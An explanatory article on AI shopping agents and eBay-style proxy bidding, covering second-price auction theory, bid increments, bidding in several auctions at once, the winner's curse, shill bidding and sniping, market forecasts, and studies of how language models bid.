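# AI agents that bid and buy for a user: how they work and where they go wrong

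## What does it mean to let an agent bid or buy for you?

A delegated trading agent is software that bids in auctions, buys from shops or bargains with sellers, using its user's money and following its user's instructions. Economists and lawyers call the person for whom an agent acts the principal, which here is the user. The agent has the power to commit the user to a purchase. A price-comparison site or a chatbot that recommends a camera can't do this, so no money is spent until the user acts on its advice.

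Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a used camera and a compatible flash for no more than $200 in total. The agent has to decide what to buy, where to look, when to buy, how much to pay for each item, and whether to ask the user first. Deciding what to buy is complicated because a flash built for one brand's cameras often loses its automatic functions on another's. The user may want to approve every payment, or may prefer to give a standing order, which authorizes the agent in advance to buy when a stated condition is met, such as "buy any working body of this model that comes up below $110".

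A user's ceiling for an item is the most they would pay rather than go without it. Suppose the user's ceiling is $200 for the camera and flash together, $130 for the camera alone, and $0 for the flash alone. The user's surplus is what a purchase is worth to them minus what they pay. If the agent finds the camera for $110 and the flash for $40, the user pays $150 for a pair worth $200 to them, which leaves a surplus of $50.

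The camera and the flash are complements because they are worth more together ($200) than the sum of their separate values ($130). Two cameras would be substitutes because the user needs only one, so a second adds little or nothing. An agent that bids on two cameras at once to improve its chances may win both and pay for one the user doesn't need. The instruction "$200 in all" leaves out this information, so an agent can pay $160 for the camera, find no flash, and leave its user $30 worse off while staying within the limit.

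Most agents now available use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. The model becomes an agent when other software turns its output into actions, such as searching a site, filling in a form or paying, and feeds back the results so that it can choose the next step. Unlike a program with fixed rules, which does only what its programmer spelled out, a language model agent can take instructions in ordinary words and handle a listing nobody foresaw. But its behaviour is harder to predict and may differ from one run to the next.

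### Who sets the price

An agent buying a particular model of camera has a different task at an auction, in a shop and with a private seller who is open to offers.

In an auction, rival bidders set the price. The agent mainly decides how high to go, so a wrong limit means losing the camera or overpaying for it. The agent also learns the final price only when the auction ends, which is awkward for a buyer who needs to know how much of the $200 will be left for the flash.

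In a shop the seller sets the price, and the agent can take it, look elsewhere or wait. The ceiling only rules out prices that are too high, such as $140 for a camera. It doesn't help the agent decide whether to buy at $125 today when the same model sold for $105 last week. For that the agent needs a target price, usually below the ceiling, at which it should stop waiting and buy.

In a negotiation, the buyer and seller use offers and counter-offers to settle on a price between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay. An agent should keep the buyer's limit secret, because a seller who learns that the agent may pay up to $130 has little reason to accept $100.

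One errand can involve more than one of these settings. For example, an agent might win the camera at auction and then haggle over the price of the flash with the remaining money.

### How a purchase goes wrong

Suppose the agent spends $195 of the user's money on equipment the user did not want. Three quite different things could have gone wrong, and nobody can tell from the receipt which one did.

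The user may have given the wrong instruction. Perhaps $200 was just a round number, and the user would gladly have paid $230 for a camera with a good lens. Or perhaps the user forgot to mention that they already own lenses that fit only one brand of camera.

Or the agent may have misread a correct instruction. It might take "$200 in all" as the limit for the camera alone, or treat $200 as the amount to spend when the user meant it as a maximum.

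Finally, the agent may understand the request but carry it out badly. It might bid on a camera listed for spare parts, place the order twice because a page loaded slowly, or miss a delivery charge that brings the total to $212.

To tell these failures apart, it helps to ask whether the user would still have been unhappy if a competent person had carried out the instruction to the letter. If so, the instruction was at fault. If the agent's plan departs from the instruction, the agent misread it, and if the plan was right but the purchase was wrong, the execution failed. The line between a wrong instruction and a misreading is not always sharp, because people leave out details that a human assistant would fill in. An agent that did not ask about the lenses, for example, could be said to have misread the request or to have received a poor one.

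The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better questions help with wrong instructions but not with double orders. A hard spending limit would have blocked the $212 purchase but not the camera at $160.

### From automatic bidding to language models

Auction sites such as eBay have offered automatic bidding since the 1990s. A program called a proxy bidder raises the user's bid step by step, up to a maximum the user has set. In 2000, researchers started the Trading Agent Competition, in which teams entered programs that bought travel packages for simulated clients. Both kinds of program worked in a single market with known rules and took their users' wishes as numbers. In the mid-2020s, companies brought ordinary shoppers agents built on language models, which can work across many sites and let users describe what they want in a sentence. Payment features for these agents have followed.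 OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent pay with the user's card once the user approves, and Walmart lets customers cap what an agent may spend.

### How much agents buy

Forecasts for this market differ widely, largely because they count different things. The media agency PHD and the research firm WARC put "agent-facilitated" consumer spending at $944 billion in 2026 and $3.35 trillion in 2030, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026). That sum covers ten countries and household spending that includes travel and utilities, though PHD and WARC expect consumers to keep making most purchase decisions themselves for the next few years. The consultancy Bain expects $300 billion to $500 billion in the United States by 2030. It counts the full value of purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete, even if a human completes the purchase, but excludes shopping in which AI helped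 only with search or discovery.

The market research firm EMARKETER has a smaller figure. Its *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven" online sales in the United States at under $50 billion in 2026 and nearly $300 billion in 2030. *US Ecommerce 2026*, by its analyst Canaves, puts those sales at 3.2% and 15.8% of all US online retail. "AI-driven" is again a looser description than "bought by an agent".

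Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* appears to supply the missing number. It cites an EMARKETER forecast that US online retail sales "completed through end-to-end agentic commerce" will reach $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion by 2030. Sales would have to grow by about 11% a year until 2028, then more than a thousandfold in two years. Two more years of 11% growth would take 1.76 to 2.17, so all four figures should probably be in the same unit.

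In the notes to its November forecast, EMARKETER (2026) describes end-to-end agentic commerce as a scenario in which agents carry out the whole purchase, from detecting a need to after-sales service. In its baseline, "purchasing remains user-directed". The scenario changes the forecast for total online sales, so the figures in trillions are probably right but probably don't measure agents' purchases. The title of an earlier EMARKETER chart, *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (2026), also refers to total sales. Lamb, in *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*, estimates that full adoption would raise sales to nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030.

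Digiday most likely printed total online sales under a what-if scenario, with the wrong unit for the early years. If all US online retail comes to $1.44 trillion in 2026, then 3.2% of it is $46 billion, in line with EMARKETER's "under $50 billion". For 2030, if $300 billion is 15.8% of the total, the total is about $1.9 trillion, and a further 12% brings that to about $2.1 trillion. Forrester, another research firm, expects all US e-commerce to reach only $1.8 trillion in 2030, so agents alone could hardly account for $2.17 trillion.

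There is no dependable public figure for sales that agents complete. State of AI, a publication that tracks the industry, notes that the software company Salesforce attributed $262 billion of online holiday sales in 2025, about 20% of the world total, to the influence of AI and agents. It says sales completed end to end by an agent were far smaller, and no major retailer had published them separately. The 2026 season looks similar so far. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, but that doesn't mean they let it pay. AI tools do seem to send shops good customers. Digiday cites Adobe's finding that in September, visitors who came from such tools were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors.

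Surveys of people's willingness to let agents buy for them suggest one reason for the gap. Okta, which sells software for managing identities and access rights, asked consumers how likely they were to let an AI agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. Digiday reports that 31% called it very or rather likely, 67% called it unlikely, and 41% would not do it at all. Among early adopters of technology, 62% would allow it. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) adds from Okta's report that only 37% of North American consumers are ready to let AI make final decisions or handle routine tasks for them, but willingness passes 50% for most uses when people can approve or undo an action.

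Ping Identity, which also sells identity software, found a much lower number. Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* reports that 3% of consumers in Ping's 2026 survey were comfortable with routine transactions without final approval. The difference may be mostly due to the question. Ping's published answers run from low-stakes support (56%) through recommendations (29%) and action with approval (5%) to those 3%, and they add up to 93%, which suggests that each person picked a single level. In the same survey, 42% would let an agent spend up to $100 and only 22% would allow no financial transactions, so the 3% is not a good estimate of how many people would ever let an agent buy something.

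Both companies sell the controls that a nervous public would ask for, and people's survey answers are a poor guide to what they do. Vendors' surveys about agents' errors deserve even less weight, because a shopper who overpaid by $20 for a camera usually doesn't know it, and one who blames the agent may have given it the wrong instruction.

Counts of actual orders are better evidence, and they are very small. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, disclosed the company's numbers on its third-quarter earnings call, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026). In the week of Halloween, agents booked four rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders, fewer than two in a million of Uber's roughly 320 million trips and orders, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. (TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* describes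 all 320 million as car rides, but the figure must include orders, because Uber's quarterly total for trips and orders combined was 4,061 million, or about 312 million a week.) The delivery firm DoorDash has received a few hundred orders in total from outside agents, compared with an average of three million deliveries a day in 2025, according to etailment's *DoorDash* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the share of bookings made through agents negligible, according to TechRadar.

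Meta says that its agent Muse alone has passed 10 million users, so a shortage of agents does not explain this. Uber's managers pointed out that booking a ride in the app takes about 50 seconds and reordering a favourite dish about 90, which leaves an agent little time to save. Finding a used camera and a matching flash can take an evening, so the delivery firms' experience may not apply to such errands. Access is another obstacle. Financial Express reports, for example, that Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop. The counts may also be somewhat low, because a company can count only the agents it recognises, and an agent working through its user's own browser can look very much like the user.

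## How does a proxy bidder use a maximum price?

Everyone who bids in an eBay auction uses a proxy bidder, and the only number they have to enter is their maximum price. According to eBay's *Automatic bidding* help page, the software then bids just enough to keep them in the lead.

The bid increment, the margin by which a new bid normally has to beat the current price, determines how much is "just enough". In eBay's dollar table the increment is $0.05 for items under $1, $1 from $25 to $99.99, $2.50 from $100 to $249.99, and $100 from $5,000 up. eBay's table for Britain has different brackets, with £1 from £15 to £59.99 and £2 from £60 to £149.99. The published tables may not always apply, so an agent should take the minimum bid from the listing. In March 2025, some users found $1 increments on items below $25, and eBay staff confirmed that this was a test (Morton, 2025, *eBay Tests Increasing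 Auction Bid Increments For Low Priced Items*).

### From a maximum to a price

*Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) explains the rules in more detail than eBay's help page does.

1. A bidder enters a maximum. The first bidder must offer at least the seller's starting price, and everyone after that at least the current price plus one increment.
2. The software compares the new maximum with the highest one so far. Whoever has the higher maximum leads, and the site keeps that figure secret.
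3. The software then sets the visible price at the second-highest maximum plus one increment. If that sum is more than the leader's maximum, the price is the leader's maximum instead. With only one bidder, the price stays at the starting price.
4. If two bidders enter the same maximum, the earlier one leads, at a price equal to that maximum.
5. When the auction closes, the leader buys at the visible price.

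If M₁ is the highest maximum, M₂ the second highest and d the increment, the price with two or more bidders is the smaller of M₁ and M₂ + d. In *The Effects of Proxy Bidding and Minimum Bid Increments within eBay Auctions*, Rogers, David and colleagues found from eBay's instructions and some trial bids that the price jumps to this amount in one move. It does not climb one increment at a time until a rival drops out, as people often imagine.

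Suppose Ana enters a maximum of $120 for a used camera with a starting price of $60. Nobody else has bid, so the price is $60. Ben then enters a maximum of $95. Ana still leads, but the price rises to $96, one $1 increment above Ben's maximum. Cal then enters a maximum of $118. Above $100, the increment is $2.50, so a full increment over Cal's maximum would be $120.50. Ana has authorised only $120, so she leads at $120.

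Cal can now work out Ana's maximum. He entered $118, and the price rose to $120 instead of $120.50, so her maximum must be $120. To beat it, he would now have to enter at least $122.50. If he had originally entered $120, Ana would have kept the lead because she bid first. With $121, he would have taken the lead at a price of $121. Catawiki's *Why did my max bid go straight to the maximum amount?* describes the same tie rule at another auction site, and the same sudden jump when a rival's limit is just below the leader's.

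A leading bidder can usually raise their own maximum without changing the price. Ockenfels and Roth note an exception in a footnote, and it applies to Ana because her maximum is less than a full increment above the second-highest bid. If she raised her maximum to $130 now, the price would rise to $120.50 even though nobody else had placed a new bid.

The minimum bid can also keep the camera from the person who values it most. Suppose Dan would pay $122 and finds the listing after Cal's bid. The lowest bid eBay will accept is $122.50, so he can't bid, and Ana gets the camera even though Dan values it more. If Dan had arrived before Cal, he could have entered $122 and won. Rogers and colleagues found this effect in simulations, where early bidders were more likely to win than late bidders with the same maximum price.

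Sellers gain from the increment only up to a point, because a larger one adds more to what the winner pays but also turns more bidders away. Rogers and colleagues matched their simulations to data on Game Boy Advance consoles, with bidders' values averaging $100. The increment that raised the most money was close to eBay's actual $2.50.

### Why enter the true ceiling?

Apart from the increment, eBay prices items like a second-price auction. In the textbook version, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In 1961, the economist William Vickrey showed that bidders in this auction can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

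The proof goes through the cases. Let v be Ana's true ceiling and r the highest bid by any rival, which she doesn't know.

Suppose she bids a higher amount, h. If r is below v, she wins and pays r, as she would have with a bid of v. If r is above h, she loses with either bid. The choice matters only when r is between v and h, because the higher bid then wins her the camera for more than it is worth to her. If her ceiling is $120 and she bids $130 against a rival's $125, she ends up $5 worse off than if she had lost.

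Now suppose she bids a lower amount, k. If r is below k, she wins with either bid and pays r, so the lower bid saves her nothing. If r is above v, she loses with either bid. If r is between k and v, the lower bid loses a camera she could have bought for less than her ceiling. For example, if she bids $100 and her rival bids $110, she misses out on $10 of surplus. Ties don't change this result, because winning at exactly v leaves her with no surplus, the same as losing.

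So bidding v is never worse than bidding any other amount, whatever the rivals do. Economists call this a dominant strategy. It works because Ana's bid affects only whether she wins, and the price she pays depends on her rivals' bids. A proxy bidder in this auction therefore doesn't need to know how many rivals there are or how much they will bid.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that Ana's value is private, which means that learning what other people would pay wouldn't change what the camera is worth to her. This may be true if she wants to take pictures with it, but not if she plans to resell it, because other bidders' offers would then help her estimate the resale price.

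The second condition is that there is only one auction. Suppose Ana would pay up to $120 rather than go without a camera, but is confident she can buy an identical one tomorrow for $100. Losing today's auction would still leave her with a surplus of $20, so she should lower today's maximum by $20, to $100.

### Where eBay departs from the theory

The increment weakens the case for entering the full ceiling. If Ana had known that Cal would enter $118, she could have entered $118.01 and paid that instead of $120. If everyone bid once without seeing a price, she could enter $117.50, a full increment below her ceiling, and be no worse off. The only auctions she would lose by doing so are those where a rival's maximum is between $117.50 and $120, and a maximum of $120 would have won those at $120, leaving her no surplus. In a live auction, the lower figure carries a risk because once the visible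 price reaches $116, eBay will refuse a bid of $117.50 but accept one of $120, which might still win for less than $120.

Economists call bidding below one's value "shading". *On the pricing rule in electronic auctions* (Hickman, 2010) calculates how much bidders should shade if they all understand the pricing rule, and uses data on eBay laptop sales to show that the difference from a pure second-price auction matters in practice. *Identification and estimation of a bidding model for electronic auctions* (Hickman, Hubbard and Paarsch, 2017) adds that ignoring the bid increment biases estimates of what eBay bidders think the goods are worth.

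A field experiment suggests that ordinary people do shade their bids below their true value. Tukiainen (2013), in *Effects of Minimum Bid Increments in Internet Auctions*, sold department-store gift cards on the Finnish site Huuto.net, which lets each seller choose the increment. He auctioned 72 identical €15 cards, split equally among increments of 1, 33 and 50 cents, then ran the same test on €50 cards with increments of 1, 66 and 100 cents. The bidders didn't know they were in an experiment. They shaded more when the increment was larger, even though Huuto.net advises buyers to enter their true value once and let the proxy bid for them.

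The result is more striking because Huuto.net waives the increment for a winner who entered their maximum before the runner-up did, so early bidders have little reason to bid below what the item is worth to them. Gift cards are a favourable case, though, because their face value gives every bidder a good idea of their worth. The buyer of a used camera may be unsure of its value by far more than one increment.

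Ockenfels and Roth show that if all bidders make their final bids at once, a bidder who enters their true ceiling never ends up more than one increment short of the best possible result, whatever the others do. On a $120 camera that is $2.50, so a proxy bidder loses little by simply entering the ceiling for a buyer like Ana. An error of $20 in the ceiling itself would matter much more.

The visible price causes a deeper problem because rivals can react to it. Ockenfels and Roth use two imaginary rivals to prove that no bidding plan on eBay is best against every opponent. The first bids the starting price and then bids very high as soon as anyone outbids him, so Ana does best to wait until the last moment, when he has no time to answer. The second never bids, so waiting gains her nothing and adds the risk that her bid arrives too late. Ana can't know which rival she is facing, so she has to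 judge when to bid, which Vickrey's sealed auction never required. Her choice also depends on the closing rule, which eBay is changing. Morton reports in *Say Goodbye To Sniping?* that in Australia, since August 2026, any bid in the final minute resets the clock to 60 seconds.

The displayed price is also a poor guide to the competition. Someone whose maximum is below the next allowed bid cannot bid, so the page doesn't show their interest. Rogers and colleagues calculated that the number of visible bids grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who wanted to bid, so a listing with four bids may have drawn many more interested buyers.

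### When winners pay their own bid

Ana paid her full $120 because Cal's maximum was within one increment of hers. Tukiainen describes online auctions as hybrids for this reason. The runner-up's maximum sets the price unless it is within one increment of the winner's, in which case the winner pays their own bid. With a large enough increment, every winner would pay their own bid, as in a first-price auction, the format many sealed tenders use.

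Entering the ceiling makes no sense in a first-price auction. If Ana bids $120 for a camera worth $120 to her, she gains nothing even when she wins. She has to bid less, and every dollar she takes off raises her surplus if she wins but makes winning less likely. For a bid b, her expected surplus is

(v − b) × (the chance that b wins).

Suppose the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $60 and $120. A bid of $110 wins five times in six and leaves a surplus of $10, so it is worth about $8.33 on average. A bid of $70 leaves a surplus of $50 but wins only one time in six, so it is worth the same. The best bid is $90, which wins half the time and leaves a surplus of $30, for an average of $15.

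These figures depend on the forecast. With two such rivals instead of one, Ana's best bid rises to $100, and with five it rises to $110. If her single rival never bids below $95, her $90 bid never wins, and she should have bid $107.50. In a sealed second-price auction, her best bid would be $120 in all of these cases.

An agent in a first-price auction therefore needs a forecast of rival bids as well as a limit. It has to estimate how many rivals there are and how high they will bid, perhaps from past sales of similar cameras, and the user can't easily check the estimate. If the agent bids $90 and loses to a bid of $92, its forecast may have been bad, or its bid may have been reasonable and lost anyway.

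### What the user still has to decide

A user on eBay chooses when to enter a maximum price, and the proxy then calculates each bid and responds to rivals immediately, at any hour. Some sites also let users bid without a proxy. According to GSA's *Bidding* page, a bidder on the US government's vehicle auction site who enters exactly the minimum makes a flat bid, while one who enters more sets up a proxy that bids up to that amount.

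The user has to judge what the camera is worth by reading the description, looking at the photographs and checking what similar cameras sell for. The proxy would bid up to $120 even if the lens were cracked, because the maximum is the only information it has about the camera's value.

The user also has to allow for costs outside the bid. eBay reminds bidders that shipping is added to the price, and there may be tax as well. Suppose Ana would pay at most $120 in total for the camera, postage is $9, and she owes 8% tax on both the price and the postage. Dividing $120 by 1.08 gives $111.11, and subtracting the postage leaves $102.11, which is the maximum she should enter. If she entered $120 and the bidding reached that amount, she would pay $139.32.

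Mistakes of this kind are hard to undo. A bid on eBay is a binding contract, and since 13 May 2026 winning bidders in the United States no longer see an option to cancel, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Makes Auctions Final, Removing Option For Buyers To Cancel Winning Bids*. They can still ask the seller to cancel, but the seller can refuse.

A language model agent could do some of this work, such as reading the postage off the listing and calculating the $102.11. But eBay's user agreement prohibits outside agents that place orders without human review (The Paypers, *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*, 2026), so Ana would probably still have to approve the bid herself.

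## When does a proxy bidder fail its user?

A proxy bidder can follow eBay's rules and still leave its user worse off. The user may have entered the wrong maximum. Even a maximum that is right for a single auction can serve the user badly if another camera is on sale the same evening, the lens has a hidden fault, or a rival bidder is the seller's friend.

### What a wrong ceiling costs

Suppose the camera is worth $120 to Ana, but she enters a maximum of $140 in a second-price auction. The mistake matters only if the highest rival bid is between $120 and $140. She then wins and overpays by the difference between that bid and $120.

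Let e be the size of the error, and let f be the probability density of the highest rival bid near Ana's true ceiling, which is roughly the chance of that bid landing within any one dollar there. The chance that it lands in the gap is about f × e. When it does, it is on average halfway across, so Ana overpays by about e/2. Her average loss per auction is therefore about

f × e × e/2 = f·e²/2.

Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $200, so f is 1/200. A $20 error then leads to a bad purchase in one auction out of ten, with an average loss of $10 per bad purchase, or $1 per auction. A $40 error leads to a bad purchase in one auction out of five, with an average loss of $20 per bad purchase, or $4 per auction. Doubling the error quadruples the cost because bad purchases become twice as common and the average loss on each one doubles.

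Setting the maximum too low costs just as much. If Ana enters $100, she loses an average of $10 of surplus, again in one auction out of ten. But she is less likely to notice, because a missed bargain looks like any other lost auction. A user who corrects an agent only after bad purchases may end up with a maximum that is too low.

An error of $2.50 costs the user less than two cents per auction on average, so most of the loss comes from occasional large errors. An agent that is right half the time and $40 off the other half costs its user $2 per auction, twice as much as one that is always $20 off. Errors also cost more when rival bids cluster around the ceiling, as they might for a common model with a well-known going price. If the highest rival bid always falls between $100 and $140, a $20 overstatement costs $5 per auction instead of $1.

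Another problem is that an agent guessing the ceiling wins more often when its guess is too high. Suppose the ceiling is $120 and the agent guesses $160 half the time and $80 the other half, so that it is right on average. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $200, the agent wins 80% of the auctions in which it guessed high and 40% of those in which it guessed low. Two thirds of its purchases therefore follow a guess that was too high.

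### Models that know the ceiling and bid something else

A language model agent may have its user's valuation of an item and still bid a different amount, whereas an ordinary proxy uses the maximum it receives.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran sealed second-price auctions with three AI bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $49. A bidder does best by bidding its value, but all four models tested bid too low on average: Claude 3.5 Haiku by $0.50, Gemini 2.0 Flash by $1.60, GPT-4o by $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B by $5.30. Some bids were $10 to $20 off, and these larger errors matter most. A bidder with a value of $35 and two truthful rivals can expect a surplus of about $5.95. Bidding $5.30 too low would reduce that by about 37 cents, and bidding $15 too low would reduce it by about $2.34.

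The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid a little under the value to keep a profit margin. That would suit a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. People tend to overbid instead. In a 1993 laboratory study, 67% of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value and 6% were below it.

When the price rose in steps and the model only had to choose whether to stay in, the average error fell to $1.20 or less for every model. In the sealed auction, errors fell by roughly half when the prompt laid out what could happen if the bidder won or lost, but prompts to think about the other bidders' beliefs made play worse overall. When the models' bids improved, their stated plans did not show a matching gain in understanding, so a user can't judge such an agent by reading its explanations.

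Instructions about risk also changed the models' bids, even though bidding one's value is best for cautious and bold bidders alike. When Zhu and colleagues told the four models to be risk-averse, average underbidding rose from $2.67 to $4.71. When the researchers told them to seek risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by an average of $8.40. A user who adds "don't take chances with my money" to a request might get worse bids.

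All four models are old, and the researchers chose them partly because they still made enough mistakes to study. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, last revised September 2026) includes GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. In second-price auctions with private values, its bids were off by an average of 0.2% of the average correct bid, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o and 54.9% for the small model Llama-3-8B. This mistake may therefore be rare in current models. But in the rising-price version, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy and then never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids.

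Small reasoning models can also go wrong after doing the sums correctly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six of them in auctions where winners pay their own bid and the agent picks from a menu of possible bids. Arithmetic mistakes explained at most 5% of the shortfall for five of the six. More often, a model ranked the best bid first in its working but then chose another, and its wrong choices tended towards the highest bid on the menu. The Qwen models and DeepSeek-8B mainly needed more room to think, and recovered 99% to 100% of the shortfall when they could write up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) before answering.

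### Two auctions for one camera

Proxy bidders can fail a user who needs one item but bids in two auctions, because each proxy works as intended without taking account of the other. Suppose Ana needs one camera, and two identical ones are on sale in separate auctions that both close at nine o'clock. To improve her chances, she enters her true ceiling of $120 in both. If she wins them at $90 and $95, she pays $185 for one camera she needs and one she doesn't, which leaves her $65 worse off than if she hadn't bid.

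The table compares four plans under three assumptions: the highest rival bid in each auction is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $200, the two auctions are independent, and a second camera is worth nothing to Ana.

| Ana's plan | Chance of no camera | Chance of two cameras | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 in one auction only | 40% | 0% | $36.00 |
| $120 in both at once | 16% | 36% | $28.80 |
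| $75 in both at once | 39% | 14% | $45.00 |
| One after the other: $84 in the first, then $120 in the second if she loses | 23% | 0% | $53.64 |

Bidding her true ceiling in both auctions is worse than skipping the second. If she must bid in both at once, her best bid is $75 in each, though she may still end up with two cameras. The last plan works only if the auctions close at different times. Since the second auction is worth $36 to her on average, she should pay no more than $84 in the first.

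In the early 2000s, Chris Preist and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard designed an agent for this problem. It bids in several rising-price auctions that close at the same time. To buy a single item, it takes the lead in the cheapest auction and bids elsewhere only if a rival outbids it, so it never leads in two auctions at once. When the auctions close at different times, the agent uses past closing prices to estimate what it could gain by waiting for a later one. It drops out of the current auction once the price makes waiting the better choice. Ana's $84 limit comes from the same reasoning.

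Patricia Anthony and Nicholas Jennings designed an agent for auctions with different rules and closing times. The user gives it a maximum price and a deadline. It recalculates how much to bid as time passes and fewer auctions remain, with settings for how much the user wants a bargain and how badly they need the item. It then bids in the one auction with the highest expected gain.

Both designs work best when the agent has time to move to another auction. If a rival outbids it in the final second and the other auctions close at the same moment, it has no auction left to bid in. A leading bid is also binding, so the agent can't drop it if a cheaper camera appears an hour later.

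### When winning is bad news

So far the camera's worth to Ana has been her own affair. But suppose the shutter may be close to wearing out. A repair would cost any buyer about the same, and everyone has to guess its condition from the same few photographs. If each bidder's estimate of the camera's worth is equally likely to be off by any amount up to $20 either way, the estimates are right on average, but the highest one usually isn't. With n bidders, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

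$20 × (n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is $12 with four bidders and $15 with seven. Economists call the resulting losses the winner's curse, since the person who wins tends to be the one who overestimated the item most.

A second-price rule reduces the winner's curse because the winner pays according to the runner-up's estimate. But if everyone bids their own estimate, the runner-up's is still $4 too high on average with four bidders and $10 too high with seven, so the winner loses money. Before bidding, Ana should ask what the camera is likely to be worth if her estimate is the highest, and set her maximum below her own estimate. The more rivals she expects, the larger the cut should be. A proxy can't make this correction for her because it has only her maximum.

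Language models also make this mistake. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o bid on items that were worth the same to every bidder, and gave each bidder only a noisy estimate of that value. In first-price auctions with four bidders, the winner lost $2.54 on average, and 24% of winners made a profit. With seven bidders, the average loss was $5.55 and no winner made a profit. In second-price auctions, winners gained $1.30 on average with four bidders and roughly broke even with five, but lost $2.83 with seven. GPT-5-mini, which bid almost perfectly when values were private, also made substantial errors when the item's value was uncertain and shared. Good bidding in private-value auctions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely bid on a used camera with unclear photographs.

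### False bids from the seller

Sellers sometimes bid on their own items, through a second account or a friend, to push up the price, which is known as shill bidding. A proxy bidder makes this easier because it immediately counters every bid below the user's maximum.

Suppose Ana has entered $120 and the only honest rival has entered $95, so the price is $96. The seller's friend bids $100, and the price rises to $102.50. He bids $110, and it rises to $112.50. When he bids $118, the price stops at $120, which reveals Ana's maximum just as it did to Cal, so he stops bidding. Ana still gets the camera, but the false bids cost her $24. The seller risks losing the real buyer, because the friend would have won the camera with a bid of $121.

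If Ana's maximum is her true ceiling, false bids can take away her surplus but can't make her pay more than the camera is worth to her. If her maximum is $20 too high, at $140, a seller who searches for it with false bids can make her pay the full $140, so the error costs her $20 in a single auction. The estimate of $1 per auction for the same error assumed that rivals' bids don't depend on her maximum. False bids also do harm when bidders are unsure what the camera is worth, because honest bidders may take them as evidence that it is in good condition.

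### Why people bid in the last seconds

Many eBay users bid just before an auction closes, a practice known as sniping. This leaves a shill bidder no time to search for the user's maximum bid, and it is also effective against honest rivals who raise their bids step by step.

Ben, for example, would pay up to $110 but has entered only $80 and plans to bid again if someone beats him. If Ana enters $120 on Monday, Ben raises his bid to $110 and she pays $112.50. If she enters $120 five seconds before the close, he has no time to respond and she pays $81. If Ben were willing to pay $130, Ana would lose the camera by bidding early but still win it for $81 by bidding late.

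In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002), Roth and Ockenfels studied late bidding in 480 auctions of computers and antiques. Half were on eBay, where the closing time was fixed, and half were on Amazon, which ran auctions at the time and extended them until ten minutes had passed without a bid. The last bid came in the final five minutes in 40% of computer auctions and 59% of antiques auctions on eBay, compared with about 3% of each kind on Amazon. Of the 240 eBay auctions, 89 had a bid in the last minute and 29 had one in the last ten seconds. Only one of the 240 Amazon auctions had a bid in the last minute.

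Procrastination can't explain such a gap, because people would procrastinate on both sites. More experienced bidders also bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests that they had learned which timing works better under each site's closing rule. The gap may still have arisen because the sites attracted different buyers and sellers. But in laboratory auctions, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, found that the closing rule alone was enough to produce the difference.

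The antiques figure fits the winner's curse. Other bidders can infer from a known dealer's early bid that a piece is probably genuine, so experts have an extra reason to wait. In a survey by Roth and Ockenfels, about 10% of the late bidders who replied gave this reason, and most of them were experienced antiques buyers. However, the survey's response rate was only 20%.

A bidder who waits risks bidding too late. In September 2000, 4.5% of the late bids placed by the sniping service eSnipe failed to get through. In the survey, 86% of late bidders had at least once started a bid that didn't arrive before the auction closed. Ana should still wait against a rival like Ben, since a 95.5% chance of a $39 surplus is far better than a certain $7.50. Against rivals who have already entered their true ceilings, waiting would gain her nothing and reduce her expected surplus by 4.5%.

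Late bidding can make sense even when nobody raises their bids step by step. Ockenfels and Roth show that if late bids sometimes fail to arrive, bidders may all do better by waiting. Suppose two people each value a camera at $120, the starting price is $60, and one late bid in ten gets lost. If both bid early, they push the price to $120 and neither gains anything. If both wait, each has a 9% chance of being the only one whose bid arrives and buying the camera for $60, for an average gain of $5.40. The seller earns less because some bids are lost. Extending the auction after a late bid removes the incentive to wait, because the other bidder has time to respond.

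Shah and colleagues tested whether a language model would respond to an auction's closing rule as people do. They put three GPT-4o bidders in a simplified eBay auction lasting ten periods, each with a private value between $0 and $99. The instructions described the rules without recommending a strategy. Bidders could raise their maximum or hold in every period, but in the last period all three decided at once, so none could respond to another's late bid. With a fixed close, the eventual winner last raised its maximum in the final period in 19 of 30 auctions, or 63%. Under a rule that extended the auction whenever a last-period bid changed the leader, this happened in 2 of 30, or 7%.

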